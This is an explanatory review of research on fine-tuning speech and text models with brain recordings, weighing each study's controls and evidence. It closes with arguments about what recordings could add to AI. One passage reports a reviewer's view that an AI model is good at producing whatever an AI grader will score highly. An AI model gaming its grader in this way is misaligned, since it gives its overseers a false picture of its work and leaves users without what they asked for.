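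But text-model features also reveal which words occur, and a speech model that learns to predict these features has to get better at recognising words. Recognising a word helps identify its phonemes. Someone who recognises the word "elephant" can tell that the clip contains an F sound without knowing what an elephant is.

Sentence type is an even weaker test of meaning. The sentences come from TIMIT, a set of recordings made for phonetics research. One group of sentences brings out differences in dialect, another packs many combinations of sounds into few words, and the third is more natural and varied. The dialect group has only two sentences, which every speaker reads, so a classifier can pick them out by recognising two fixed strings of sounds. Telling the other two groups apart may depend on how densely the sounds are packed. Moussa and Toneva themselves describe the task as a measure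 of "phonetic understanding" in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, published the following year.

Sequence understanding looks like the best test of the six. A model that hears "Wake me up at eight o'clock" has to identify the requested action as setting an alarm. Brain-tuning helped on this task, but Moussa and colleagues cite earlier work showing that speech models rely on phonetic features to classify such commands, and the sound of "wake me up" may well be enough. Text-model features brought no gain, which would be odd if the classifier needed meaning. A stricter version would train on some wordings of each request and test on others that share no important words.

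The researchers also examined the models' features directly. They collected 2,000 words, each with words that mean something similar and words that sound similar, and calculated

$$d=D_{\text{meaning}}-D_{\text{sound}},$$

where the two terms are the average distances, in the model's features, between a word and its neighbours in meaning and in sound. In the original models, words that sound alike lie much closer together than words that mean similar things, so $d$ is positive. After brain-tuning, $d$ fell in the late layers. This fits the semantic interpretation, but $d$ can also fall because words that sound alike have moved apart. If $D_{\text{meaning}}$ stays at 0.8 while $D_{\text{sound}}$ grows from 0.3 to 0.5, then $d$ drops from 0.5 to 0.3, and the model has only become better at telling similar sounds apart. Better phoneme recognition would produce exactly this.

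The experiment shows that matched scans improved the models' features for several speech tasks, but not that the improvement was in representing meaning rather than in recognising sounds and words.

### Which layers improve

*Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (June 2025) examines Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT layer by layer. In the original models, the upper-middle layers best predict activity in the late language regions, and the last layers predict it about as poorly as the first. In these models, the same layer best predicts both the language regions and the primary auditory regions. After brain-tuning, the last layers best predict the language regions. This order is closer to the brain's, where sound reaches the auditory cortex before the language regions.

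Spectral information is easiest to read from the early layers, both before and after brain-tuning. For phonemes and sentence type, tuning moves the best layers from the upper middle to the end of the network. Performance on word identity hardly changes. Moussa and Toneva suggest that the original models already did very well on it, or that simple features such as the number of phonemes are enough to tell the 35 command words apart.

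These results mean that a higher average over layers may not reflect an improvement in the best layer. Suppose an original model scores 0.75 in its best layer and 0.60 in each of its last four. If tuning raises the last four to 0.75 and changes nothing else, the average over 12 layers rises by 0.05, but a developer who already uses the best layer gains nothing. The marked gains on phonemes and sentence type suggest that tuning did more than bring the last layers up to the level of the best one, though an average over layers can't show how much more.

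The layers may also have changed order because brain-tuning attaches its head to the last layer, which then has to hold whatever information the target requires. A target taken from a text model might produce the same order, but the paper compares the brain-tuned models only with the originals, so it doesn't test this.

### Smaller updates and a test of word meaning

Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *BrainWavLM*, used three of the volunteers from the same dataset, each of whom had listened to 94 to 103 stories, or about 18 to 20 hours. Their speech model, WavLM, resembles HuBERT. They trained it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each large matrix $M$ of the network fixed and adds a small correction:

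$$M'=M+BA .$$

If $M$ has $768\times768$ entries, changing it freely requires adjusting 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ has 4 columns and $A$ has 4 rows, so training adjusts only $2\times768\times4=6{,}144$ numbers. Vattikonda and colleagues corrected three matrices in each of nine layers this way, adjusting about 166,000 numbers in total, and predicted the scans from the ninth layer. This worked about as well as adjusting the whole network and was more stable.

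Tuning on the whole cortex improved the prediction of held-out scans by 12.5% on average. Tuning on features from LLaMA, a 33-billion-parameter text model, improved it by 11.1%. That is almost nine tenths of the gain from tuning on scans, even though tuning on scans directly trains the model for this measure.

Prediction got worse in the early auditory cortex. Vattikonda and colleagues suspected that the auditory voxels were outnumbered, since they make up only about 2% of the cortex. When they tuned on the auditory cortex alone, the average gain there was 5.5%, compared with 4% after tuning on the whole cortex.

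The model tuned only on auditory cortex improved predictions outside that region by 11%, compared with 13% for the model tuned on everything. Recordings from a small region that mainly processes sound thus produced most of the gain in regions that process language. Moussa and colleagues had expected that tuning on auditory voxels alone would not improve a model's semantic understanding. If they are right, better alignment with language regions is poor evidence of better semantic understanding, because tuning on auditory voxels alone can produce most of the gain in alignment.

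Vattikonda and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model's features encode word meaning. They trained a linear regression to predict each spoken word's GloVe embedding from those features. GloVe represents each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings. Brain-tuning greatly improved the predictions on held-out stories, especially in the deeper layers, and by the ninth layer they were about as good as those from a model trained on LLaMA's features. Tuning on the whole cortex also reduced the acoustic information in the later layers.

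This is stronger evidence than results on phonemes or sentence type, because the target describes what words mean, but it still doesn't show whether the model represents a word's meaning or only recognises the word. A model that identifies "dog" more reliably will also predict the embedding of "dog" more accurately. A useful control would assign each word a random list of 300 numbers. If brain-tuning improved the prediction of those lists just as much, the gain would come from recognition. Testing on words that never occurred in the regression's training stories would also help distinguish meaning from recognition.

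### A television soundtrack and 19 audio tasks

Freteault, Le Clei and colleagues (2025) used the widest set of downstream tasks, in *Alignment of auditory artificial networks with massive individual fMRI brain data*. Six volunteers each spent 36 hours in a scanner watching four seasons of the sitcom *Friends*. The researchers tuned SoundNet, a convolutional network with fewer than three million parameters, on the soundtrack and scans from the first three seasons and kept the fourth for testing. For most volunteers, tuning improved predictions of brain activity by 15% to 30% in the regions that improved most. Some of these regions were in the visual cortex, perhaps because television usually shows the speaker's face.

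Freteault and colleagues then tested the tuned networks on HEAR, a public benchmark of 19 audio tasks that range from detecting speech to identifying musical notes. The tuned networks did significantly better than the original SoundNet on 12 tasks and worse on two, one of which was identifying the language of a recording. On average they moved up two places in a ranking with 29 other models.

The biggest rise in rank was in identifying where a gunshot was recorded, a task with less than two minutes of training audio. Some tuned networks overtook up to 18 other models. The second biggest was in recognising the percussion instruments of Beijing opera, a task with about 15 minutes of training audio. This pattern fits the theory of privileged information, which predicts that gains will be concentrated where labels are scarce. But scores on very small datasets also vary more by chance, and ranks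 can exaggerate small differences. Most models scored around 0.95 on the opera task, so a tiny improvement could move a network up many places.

A more serious problem is that Freteault and colleagues compared the tuned networks with the original SoundNet, not with versions trained on shuffled scans or on the soundtrack alone. SoundNet dates from 2016 and was among the weakest models on many of the tasks, so almost any further training might have helped it. The breadth of the gains also fits this explanation, since a viewer's response to a sitcom seems unlikely to contain information about the location of a gunshot. Without those controls, the result shows that brain-tuning didn't damage a small network's general abilities, but not whether the scans improved them.

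### Tuning on several people at once

A model tuned on one person's scans may learn that person's peculiarities. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) tuned Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT jointly on scans from three people, each of whom had listened to about 16 hours of stories. They mapped all the scans onto a common model of the cortical surface, so that each position corresponded to roughly the same place in every brain, and used one prediction head for everyone. For each batch of audio, they updated the model on each person's response in turn. Averaging the responses first gave worse results, possibly because it discards information found in only one person's scan.

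The tuned models had up to 50% higher brain alignment. Fitting an encoding model to someone who took no part in the tuning required only about a fifth of the usual scanning data to match the original model's best score, compared with about two fifths after tuning on a single person. The improvement carried over to 16 people from another laboratory's dataset, who had listened to a different story, so the models had learned something that listeners share.

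Additional audio without brain scans did not improve alignment. Llama 2's features did, but as the amount of data grew, the improvement levelled off below that from brain-tuning. Brain recordings are therefore more useful than text-model features for predicting brain activity.

Moussa and Toneva tested only two downstream tasks, phonemes and sentence type. On these, the brain-tuned model improved with more tuning data and eventually matched the model trained on Llama 2's features, but did not overtake it. The three volunteers spent a total of about 48 hours listening in the scanner, which would cost about \$45,000 at the \$935 an hour that Banville and colleagues estimate for standard fMRI. A freely available text model provides the same result on these tasks. Performance was still rising, so more scans might change the comparison. Tasks that text-model features don't help with would be a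 better place to look for an advantage.

### Later work on predicting brains

Three papers from 2026 show that brain-tuned features generalise well to new brains, new instruments and larger models. They focus on predicting brain activity, which matters to neuroscientists and designers of brain-computer interfaces, and don't show whether the models improved at anything else.

Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026), in *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG*, tuned WavLM on fMRI and then used its features to predict recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. The electrode data came from nine patients, none of whom had taken part in the fMRI experiment, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The fMRI captured one image every two seconds, so it couldn't represent changes faster than 0.25 cycles per second. Tuning nevertheless reduced the power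 of the prediction error by 0.6% above that frequency, compared with 1.16% below it. Reducing the fMRI to one image every four seconds before tuning made virtually no difference.

These improvements are small, but they make it unlikely that brain-tuning merely fits quirks of the scanner or the blood response. The gain grew with the logarithm of the number of stories, so going from 40 stories to 80 should help only as much as going from 10 to 20. Vaidya and colleagues note that training on phonemes or semantic features can also make a speech model more brain-like, but they didn't test whether that would improve the electrode predictions as much.

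Moussa and Toneva (2026), in *RABBiT*, built a model that takes audio and predicts the fMRI response of people it has no scans from. It starts from Wav2vec2.0, adjusted with LoRA, and learns which parts of the recent speech matter for each brain region. For one region of person $s$, the prediction is

$$\hat r_s=a(z)\,G+b(z)\,U_s .$$

Here $z$ summarises the speech for that region. The matrix $G$ contains the response patterns everyone shares, $U_s$ contains those in which the person differs from the group, and $a$ and $b$ set how strongly the current speech evokes each pattern. For a new person, the model uses the average of the individual patterns. If a few minutes of scans are available, the researchers update only $b$, about 115,000 numbers across all regions, instead of the roughly 200 million in an ordinary encoding model.

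The researchers trained RABBiT on scans of six people watching *Friends* and tested it on 324 others listening to stories. It predicted the average response in language regions better than TRIBEv2, a model about 80 times larger. TRIBEv2 is designed for video, sound and text together, so an audio-only test favours a speech model such as RABBiT. When the researchers left the speech model frozen instead of brain-tuning it, performance dropped to about 60% of the full model's. Starting from a larger speech model made almost no difference. Adding the *Moth* recordings to the training data didn't consistently help, so more scans don't always improve predictions, at least when they come from different experiments.

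*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (Ying, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) applied LoRA to nine models that process video, sound and text, with 4.7 to 104 billion parameters. The scans again came from people watching *Friends*. The correlation rose for every model, by 0.032 to 0.066. For Qwen3-Omni, it rose from 0.291 to 0.326. Adjusting all 20 billion parameters in the part of the network the study used did no better than LoRA.

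The gain disappeared when Ying and colleagues shifted the scans out of sync with the film, so it depends on the match between stimulus and response. When they tuned the model on three volunteers and tested it on a fourth, refitting only the final prediction layer, 97% of the gain remained.

The researchers also estimated how much each kind of input contributed to Qwen3-Omni's predictions. After tuning, the contribution of sound rose by 39% and that of the transcript fell by 17%. This shows that a model can get better at predicting brain activity while relying less on written words. The model may still have relied on language as much as before, because the soundtrack contains the dialogue as well as music, laughter and tone of voice.

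Brain-tuning can thus still improve brain prediction in models a thousand times larger than the ones Moussa and colleagues used. But the downstream gains they found shrank as their models grew, and they tested nothing near this size. To find out whether brain-tuning also makes a large model better at tasks, researchers would have to compare the original model, the adapted one, and a version trained on text-model features on the same downstream tests.

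## Text language models trained with brain recordings

On some speech tasks, features from a text model were at least as good a training target as brain scans. A text language model already learns such features in pretraining, so brain recordings can improve it only if they supply something that a large body of text lacks or that the model has failed to learn from it.

### BERT and a chapter of *Harry Potter*

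*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) reported the first experiment of this kind on a modern text model. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, which had learned from books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words, to predict brain recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, one word every half second. They had fMRI from nine readers and MEG from eight, with some readers in both groups. The model predicted each fMRI image from the preceding 20 words. For MEG, which is faster, it predicted 6,120 values for each content word (306 sensors at 20 moments). The researchers trained the model on three quarters of the chapter and tested it on the rest.

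The tuned BERT predicted fMRI better than the original BERT with a fitted linear head, especially in language regions. To test whether the change transferred between people, Schwartz and colleagues tuned BERT on the reader whose brain activity was most predictable, froze it, and fitted a new linear head for each other reader. The tuned model still predicted fMRI better than the original. However, all the readers read the same chapter, so what transferred could include simple properties of the text, such as where its sentences end.

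Transfer between types of recording was less clear. Tuning on MEG before fMRI slightly improved fMRI predictions for some readers and left them unchanged or made them worse for others, although many readers showed some improvement in language regions. A model trained on everyone's fMRI and MEG at once beat the original BERT but not the models tuned on individuals.

Schwartz and colleagues then ran two of the tuned models on GLUE, a set of English tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence implies another. Most scores changed by less than a point. The largest gains were from 61.0 to 65.4 on RTE, a small test of implication, and from 89.0 to 91.7 on QNLI, which involves judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Both models did slightly worse at rating how similar two sentences are. The researchers concluded only that tuning did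 no harm and might or might not have helped. Their caution was justified because RTE's development set has only 277 questions, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 12 questions.

### Bilingual readers

Negi, Oota and Deniz (2025), in *Inducing bias from bilingual brains into language models*, asked whether tuning a model on brain recordings of people reading in one language could improve it in another. Earlier work had found that bilingual people represent meaning in much the same way in both languages. Six native Mandarin speakers fluent in English read 11 stories from *The Moth* in both languages during fMRI scans. For each reader, the researchers tuned an English BERT on recordings from the English sessions and a Chinese BERT on those from the Chinese sessions, using seven of the stories. They tested the models on GLUE and on CLUE, a similar set of Chinese tests.

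They report improvement on most tests, but their counts include ties. The table lists ties separately and gives the average change in score, calculated from their published results.

| Model and tests | Better | Equal | Worse | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English BERT, English tests | 9 | 0 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Chinese BERT, Chinese tests | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Chinese BERT, English tests | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.0 |
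| English BERT, Chinese tests | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.3 |

The models improved slightly in the language used for tuning, mostly in English, but showed no average gain in the other language. On one of the tied tests, every model scored exactly 10.66 before and after tuning, which suggests that none had learned the task.

These results also cast doubt on the gains in the *Harry Potter* experiment. Schwartz and colleagues took their scores for the original BERT from another group's published figures. Negi and colleagues' untuned English BERT scored 91.5 on QNLI and 67.2 on RTE. Against those scores, the QNLI gain nearly disappears and the RTE gain becomes a loss. The two groups may have used slightly different versions of BERT, but the baselines differ by as much as the reported gains.

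The full study, *Brain-informed Fine-tuning for improved multilingual understanding in Language Models* (Negi, Oota and colleagues, 2025), added models pretrained on many languages and reports stronger results. When tuned and tested in the same language, the single-language models improved on 7 of 9 English tests and 6 of 7 Chinese tests, and the multilingual models improved on 8 of 9 and 7 of 7. When tuned in one language and tested in the other, the single-language models improved on 8 of 9 English tests and the multilingual models on all 9, while the Chinese counts stayed the same. Results also improved in two of three cases for German, French and Spanish, languages that the readers weren't fluent in.

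Counts like these are only moderate evidence. If each test were a coin toss, tuning would appear to help in seven or more of nine tests about 9% of the time, and results from the same tuned model aren't independent. Oddly, tuning also helped at least as often in the other language as in the same one. This would be expected if the scans taught the model something about meaning that both languages share, but also if further training helped in general.

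Comparing bilingual with monolingual readers helps to distinguish these explanations. Scans from bilingual readers gave better results in six of seven comparisons, and Negi and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes specifically from bilingual brain data. If any scan would do, the two groups should have given similar results. But scans from two small groups can also differ in noise, so the comparison needs repeating with more readers and a permuted control.

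### Stripping out what predicts the brain

Merlin and Toneva took the opposite approach in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, stripping text models of the information that predicts brain activity and testing what else the models lost.

They used three models: BERT, GPT-2 small and a version of Llama with one billion parameters. One set of recordings came from eight readers of the *Harry Potter* chapter, with 1,211 images each. The other came from six people reading 11 *Moth* stories, with 4,028 images each. Training combined two objectives,

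$$\mathcal L=0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{lm}}+10\,\mathcal L_{\text{brain}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{brain}}=-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\operatorname{corr}(\hat r_v,r_v)^2 .$$

The language-modelling loss $\mathcal L_{\text{lm}}$ is the ordinary word-prediction error on the same text. The brain loss falls as a linear head more accurately predicts activity in the voxels $V$ in language regions.

If training simply minimised both losses, this would be a form of brain-tuning. Merlin and Toneva instead placed a gradient reversal layer between the model and the brain head. It leaves the features unchanged on their way to the head, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back. In simplified form, each training step changes the head's weights $W$ and the model's parameters $\theta$ as follows, where $\eta$ is the step size:

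$$W\leftarrow W-10\,\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{brain}}}{\partial W},\qquad
\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(0.1\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{lm}}}{\partial\theta}-10\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{brain}}}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

As the head learns to predict the scans from any useful feature, the model changes its features to make those predictions fail. Squaring the correlation prevents the model from simply driving it from, say, 0.3 to −0.3, which would leave just as much information about the brain in its features.

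This kind of training could damage a model whatever the target is, so the permuted control went through the same procedure, including the reversal, with the scans in shuffled order. Merlin and Toneva call it the "brain preserving" model, because the head can learn little from shuffled scans and training puts little pressure on the model to discard what predicts the real ones. They compared the two models only for readers where the stripped model had significantly lower brain alignment than the control and the two predicted words about equally well. For BERT and the novel, six of the eight readers met these conditions.

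They then tested both models on more than 200 datasets from Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic knowledge. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier to predict the answer from the model's features. The answer might be whether a verb agrees with its subject, which noun a pronoun refers to, or whether a sentence contains a negation. They trained each classifier six times from different random starts and counted a win for a model only if it was significantly better on that dataset.

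The stripped models won less often than the controls overall (p < 0.05). They also did worse on average in each of the five subfields (syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning and discourse), but none of these average differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. The overall results for each combination of model and recordings were as follows.

| Model and recordings | Stripped model worse than control? | Brain-tuned model better than original? |
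|---|---|---|
| BERT, novel | Yes (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| BERT, stories | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.05) |
| GPT-2, novel | Not quite (p = 0.055) | No significant difference |
| GPT-2, stories | No consistent effect | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, novel | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Llama, stories | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.01) |

The row for GPT-2 and the stories is a weak test because the procedure had removed little brain-predictive information, and brain alignment dropped significantly for only three readers. BERT tuned on the novel did worse in all five subfields. In the other three combinations with a clear overall effect, the significant losses were in syntax and either semantics or morphology.

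### Whether the removal shows that recordings add anything

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is important for linguistic competence. Their experiment does support the claim that the information a text model shares with the brain includes much linguistic information. This matters because simple confounds such as sentence length and position often account for much of a brain alignment score. If the shared information were only sentence length, removing it should have done little harm to the model's performance on tests of pronouns or negation.

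This doesn't show that recordings would give a model anything new, because the procedure only removed information that the model had already learned from text. Readers' brains respond to the grammar and meaning of what they read, so a model that represents grammar and meaning will predict some of their brain activity. Removing whatever makes this prediction possible will then remove some grammar and meaning. If the brain head had to predict the number of nouns in a sentence instead, removing everything correlated with that number would presumably also make the model do worse on tests of grammar, but that wouldn't make noun counts a useful new source of training data.

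So the experiment is evidence that recordings hold relevant information, but not that text fails to supply it.

Brain alignment may simply be a by-product of learning language well. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) trained four text models on book summaries, without brain recordings, and their brain alignment rose in every language region examined. Three of the models got no better at predicting words, so the rise seems to come from a better understanding of the narrative. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain–LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared seven models with the brains of 112 English, Chinese or French speakers and found that brain alignment follows the language of a model's training text. Both results suggest that more or better text can provide much of what predicts brain activity.

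The permuted control also doesn't rule out that some of the lost competence came from a larger overall change to the model. With shuffled scans, the head finds nothing that reliably predicts them, so the reversed corrections largely cancel out over time. With matched scans, the corrections keep pushing in a consistent direction and probably move the model further from where it started. A better control would remove another property that the model's features predict equally well, such as the features of a different text model. If that reduced competence as much, the loss would not be specific to removing brain-related information.

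### What the brain-tuned models add

Merlin and Toneva also trained models without the reversal, so that they learned to predict the scans while continuing to predict words. These brain-tuned models beat the permuted control in all six combinations (p < 0.001 in each), with significant average gains in syntax and semantics.

However, the two models differ in more than whether the scans match the text, because the control was trained with a reversed gradient and the brain-tuned model wasn't. If reversing the gradient from the brain-prediction head harms a model even when the scans are shuffled, the brain-tuned model would do better than the control without having learned anything from the brain. The right control is a model trained to predict shuffled scans without the reversal, like the one Moussa and colleagues used for speech.

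The comparison with the original models avoids this problem, and its results are weaker. Brain-tuning brought a significant overall gain in four of the six combinations. In the other two, the original model did better in some subfields. Both of these used the smaller *Harry Potter* dataset, though Llama improved with the same recordings. The brain-tuned model has a different advantage over the original, since it was also trained to predict words in the stories. Comparing it with a model fine-tuned on the stories alone, with no brain head, would show how much of the gain comes from the scans.

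The size of the gain is also unclear, because a win means only that a difference is statistically reliable, and even a fraction of a point can be reliable if the six runs vary little. The tests also measure only what a classifier can extract from the features, not whether the model writes better.

The brain-tuned models slightly strengthen the case that the recordings make a real contribution, since their results are consistent with one. The stripped models would have lost competence whether or not the recordings contributed anything.

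### Moral judgements

Brain recordings are hard to use to improve a text model's grammar, because the model has already seen an enormous number of grammatical sentences. They might help more with abilities that text conveys less well. One group of researchers tried this with moral judgement, using fMRI data from an MIT study in which volunteers read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral acts, including intentional and accidental violations, and rated each on a four-point scale.

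The researchers fine-tuned four models, ranging from BERT-base to the much larger DeBERTa-v2-xlarge. They trained the models to predict the volunteers' brain activity, condensed to 1,024 numbers, and to judge everyday scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with agreed answers. They trained the comparison models on ETHICS alone.

The recordings brought no consistent improvement across 450 training runs. Only BERT-large showed promise, gaining about 1 point on the harder of two test sets and 2.5 on the other, but both gains were within the margin of error. Brain alignment didn't rise either, even in regions associated with moral judgement and with understanding other people's thoughts.

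This second failure limits what can be concluded from the first. If training on the scans didn't make the models' features any better at predicting scans, the information probably never got into the features, and the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been useful there. One difficulty is that each scenario spans many brain images, while the model makes a single prediction. The researchers tried averaging the images, using one from the middle or near the end, and using one for each sentence. The image near the end worked best for three of the four models.

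They had also hoped to test whether scans add anything to the volunteers' ratings, but they didn't run that comparison. It is crucial because ratings are far cheaper to collect than scans. They describe the whole attempt as inconclusive and don't regard it as strong evidence against the idea.

### Logic problems

An experiment on deductive reasoning had more success. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used fMRI from ten adults who had solved 70 short logic problems. In half of the problems, the volunteers had to work out from statements about made-up things ("blons") whether something was pink or young, and in the other half they had to put people in order of speed or height. Each problem had three premises and a conclusion, and the volunteers pressed one of two buttons to say whether the conclusion followed.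 They were right 86% of the time, and the ten text models were right between 71% and 97% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues first measured brain alignment in regions involved in deduction. Alignment reached about 76% of the noise ceiling across all the problems, but only about 27% within each of the two problem types. The difference arises mostly because models and brains both distinguish the two types, which requires no reasoning. The ceiling is a correlation of just under 0.3, so 27% of it is a correlation of only about 0.08 between predicted and measured activity.

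For training, they fitted a linear map $W$ from each layer's features to each person's voxels and then held it fixed. They fine-tuned the model with

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}-\lambda\sum_{q}\frac{1}{|P_q|}\sum_{p\in P_q}\sum_{l}\operatorname{sim}\big(W_{p,l}\,h_l(q),\,r_{p,q}\big).$$

The first term is the usual error on the correct answer, "true" or "false". The second covers only problems $q$ that the model got wrong, and only the people $P_q$ who got them right. For each of these people, it rewards the model for changing its features $h_l(q)$ in layer $l$ so that the brain activity predicted from them is closer to the recorded activity $r_{p,q}$.

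The researchers tested the models on new problems with different made-up words and with the premises in every possible order. Training on the scans as well as the labels raised accuracy in all ten models, by 0.5 to 6.4 points and by 2.2 on average. The largest gain they highlight is 13.2 points, for Mistral-7B on a kind of logic absent from the training problems. That figure is less reliable than the averages because it compares only the best of five runs for each training method. Five of the models also improved in a second experiment, which used fMRI from people comparing the shapes and textures of pictures.

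When Xiao and colleagues replaced the scans with random numbers, accuracy was still higher than with training on labels alone, probably because the second term gives extra weight to the problems the model got wrong, whatever the target. Real scans produced significantly larger gains, which is the best evidence in the paper that the recordings contributed something.

As in the Brain2Model experiments, though, random numbers are a weaker control than shuffled scans. Shuffling the scans among problems of the same type would show whether it matters which scan goes with which problem. It is also surprising that such noisy data should help. The map $W$ has thousands of weights per voxel, and the researchers fitted it separately for each type of problem, on about 35 examples.

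Another possible explanation is that the scans revealed the correct answers. The volunteers answered by pressing a button, and the recorded regions include the precentral gyrus, which contains the part of the brain that controls the hands. Because the method uses only scans from people who answered correctly, their movements could reveal whether the correct answer was "true" or "false". Xiao and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the scans with the correct labels. The labels did no better than random numbers, which makes this explanation unlikely. They didn't test response times, which may also affect the scans. Response times would show which problems people found hard, and they can be measured without a brain scanner.

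The researchers also shifted the features of six models while the models were answering, in a direction derived from the scans, and corrected all their mistakes. This is the paper's most striking result, but it proves less than it seems to, because the question had only two possible answers and any shift large enough to change a wrong answer would correct it. The program also checked the answer every few steps, stopped as soon as it was right, and could try up to ten people's scans. Random numbers corrected fewer mistakes, so the scans did provide better directions. However, the largest shifts made about 38% of the answers that were already right wrong. This form of the method also needs a recording for the problem the model is solving, so the recording isn't privileged information. An average direction, which needs no new recordings, improved four of the six models on new problems.

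Training on the scans didn't consistently raise brain alignment by the usual measure. Xiao and colleagues point out that this measure covers all the problems, including those that people got wrong, while their method uses only the problems where a person can correct the model. Their result therefore supports using selected recordings as corrections more than it supports making models more like brains in general.

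Logic problems are also among the easiest tasks to label, because a program can generate them with their answers. The researchers added up to 192 such problems to the original 70 when training Mistral-7B, and the scans still helped. But their test set contained 1,600 generated problems, each in six orders. Training on that many would take little extra effort and would show whether the scans still help when labels are plentiful.

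## What neural recordings could add to AI trained on human behaviour

Recordings look more promising for abilities that, unlike logic, are hard to label at all, such as noticing that a plan is failing or sensing that someone can't be trusted. Text and ratings show the results of these abilities but little of the thinking behind them. The argument that recordings could help has five premises:

1. Human behaviour leaves open which mental processes produced it.
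2. Neural recordings reveal some of what behaviour leaves out.
3. Training can transfer that information into a model.
4. Recordings provide it better, for the money, than cheaper sources.
5. What the model acquires is something we want it to have.

Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about 17%.

### What behaviour leaves out

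In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and colleagues apply the title phrase to brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. They list metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when the situation changes), lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (forming a new explanation from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence. People mostly monitor their thinking in private, and an insight happens once and leaves little trace online. *Cognitive Dark Matter* argues that this is why AI is "jagged", excellent at some tasks that people find hard and poor at some that they find easy.

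Their example is a web app with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. Leading models from late 2025 wrote good code for the board and the movable pieces, but often set up illegal positions. When the researchers pointed out the errors to Claude Code, a programming agent, it kept repeating the failed approach. It could have checked the positions with a chess library it had already imported.

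Different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a child who has memorised the times tables up to 12 and a child who can multiply give the same answers up to 12 × 12. A brain scan might show which child is which, but so would asking them both for 13 × 14. The right behavioural data can therefore distinguish between processes, and AI companies have been collecting a great deal of behavioural data.

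Progress since late 2025 also shows that AI can gain some of the listed abilities without recordings. Mineault and colleagues surveyed 37 benchmarks that AI companies use and found only two clear tests of the neglected abilities. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, which they cite as a test of cognitive flexibility. AI has since done very well on the next test in the series.

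That test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player in a simple game without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In the second setting, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, but humans were supposed to be especially good at discovering unfamiliar rules.

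Reinforcement learning further weakens the premise. A model attempts a problem many times, and a program rewards the attempts that pass a check, such as a test of whether a proof is valid. The model learns from its own attempts and can find methods that no one has written down, so a gap in human text needn't become a gap in the model. In principle, any test that can score an ability automatically can also serve as the reward for training it.

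This works less well where no program can tell success from failure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and is good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, though OpenAI's chief executive also said the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with. The review supports the claim that AI is jagged, but it is weaker evidence that human behaviour lacks the necessary information, because Mowshowitz adds that this problem had seemed solved. If earlier models were better at working out what users wanted, the new model's difficulty more likely comes from how OpenAI trained it.

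### The reply from long tasks

Mineault and colleagues have a reply to the evidence of progress, based on how success falls off as tasks get longer. Let $t_{50}$ be the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, and $t_{80}$ the same for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, the ratio would be

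$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}}=\frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5}\approx 0.32 .$$

A lower ratio means the risk of failure falls as the work goes on, as it would for someone who notices mistakes and fixes them. The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It has been about 0.2 for leading models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, even though $t_{50}$ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours. It is about 0.04 for people.

The difference matters most on tasks much longer than those a model can reliably complete. On tasks ten times as long as $t_{80}$, the curves Mineault and colleagues fitted imply success rates of 11% with a constant risk, 34% for recent models and 60% for people. The researchers conclude that the later stages of training have recovered some but not all of the missing functions, and that recent models have improved by making fewer errors per step rather than by recovering from them better.

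However, the shape of a curve is weak evidence about metacognition. If a set of tasks mixes easy and hard ones, or the workers differ in skill, the risk will also seem to fall over time, because the least promising attempts fail first. The people in the comparison also had a much shorter $t_{50}$ than Mythos, about 90 minutes compared with 16 hours. If both fitted curves are extended, people overtake Mythos only on tasks that take more than 200 hours, well outside the range of the human data.

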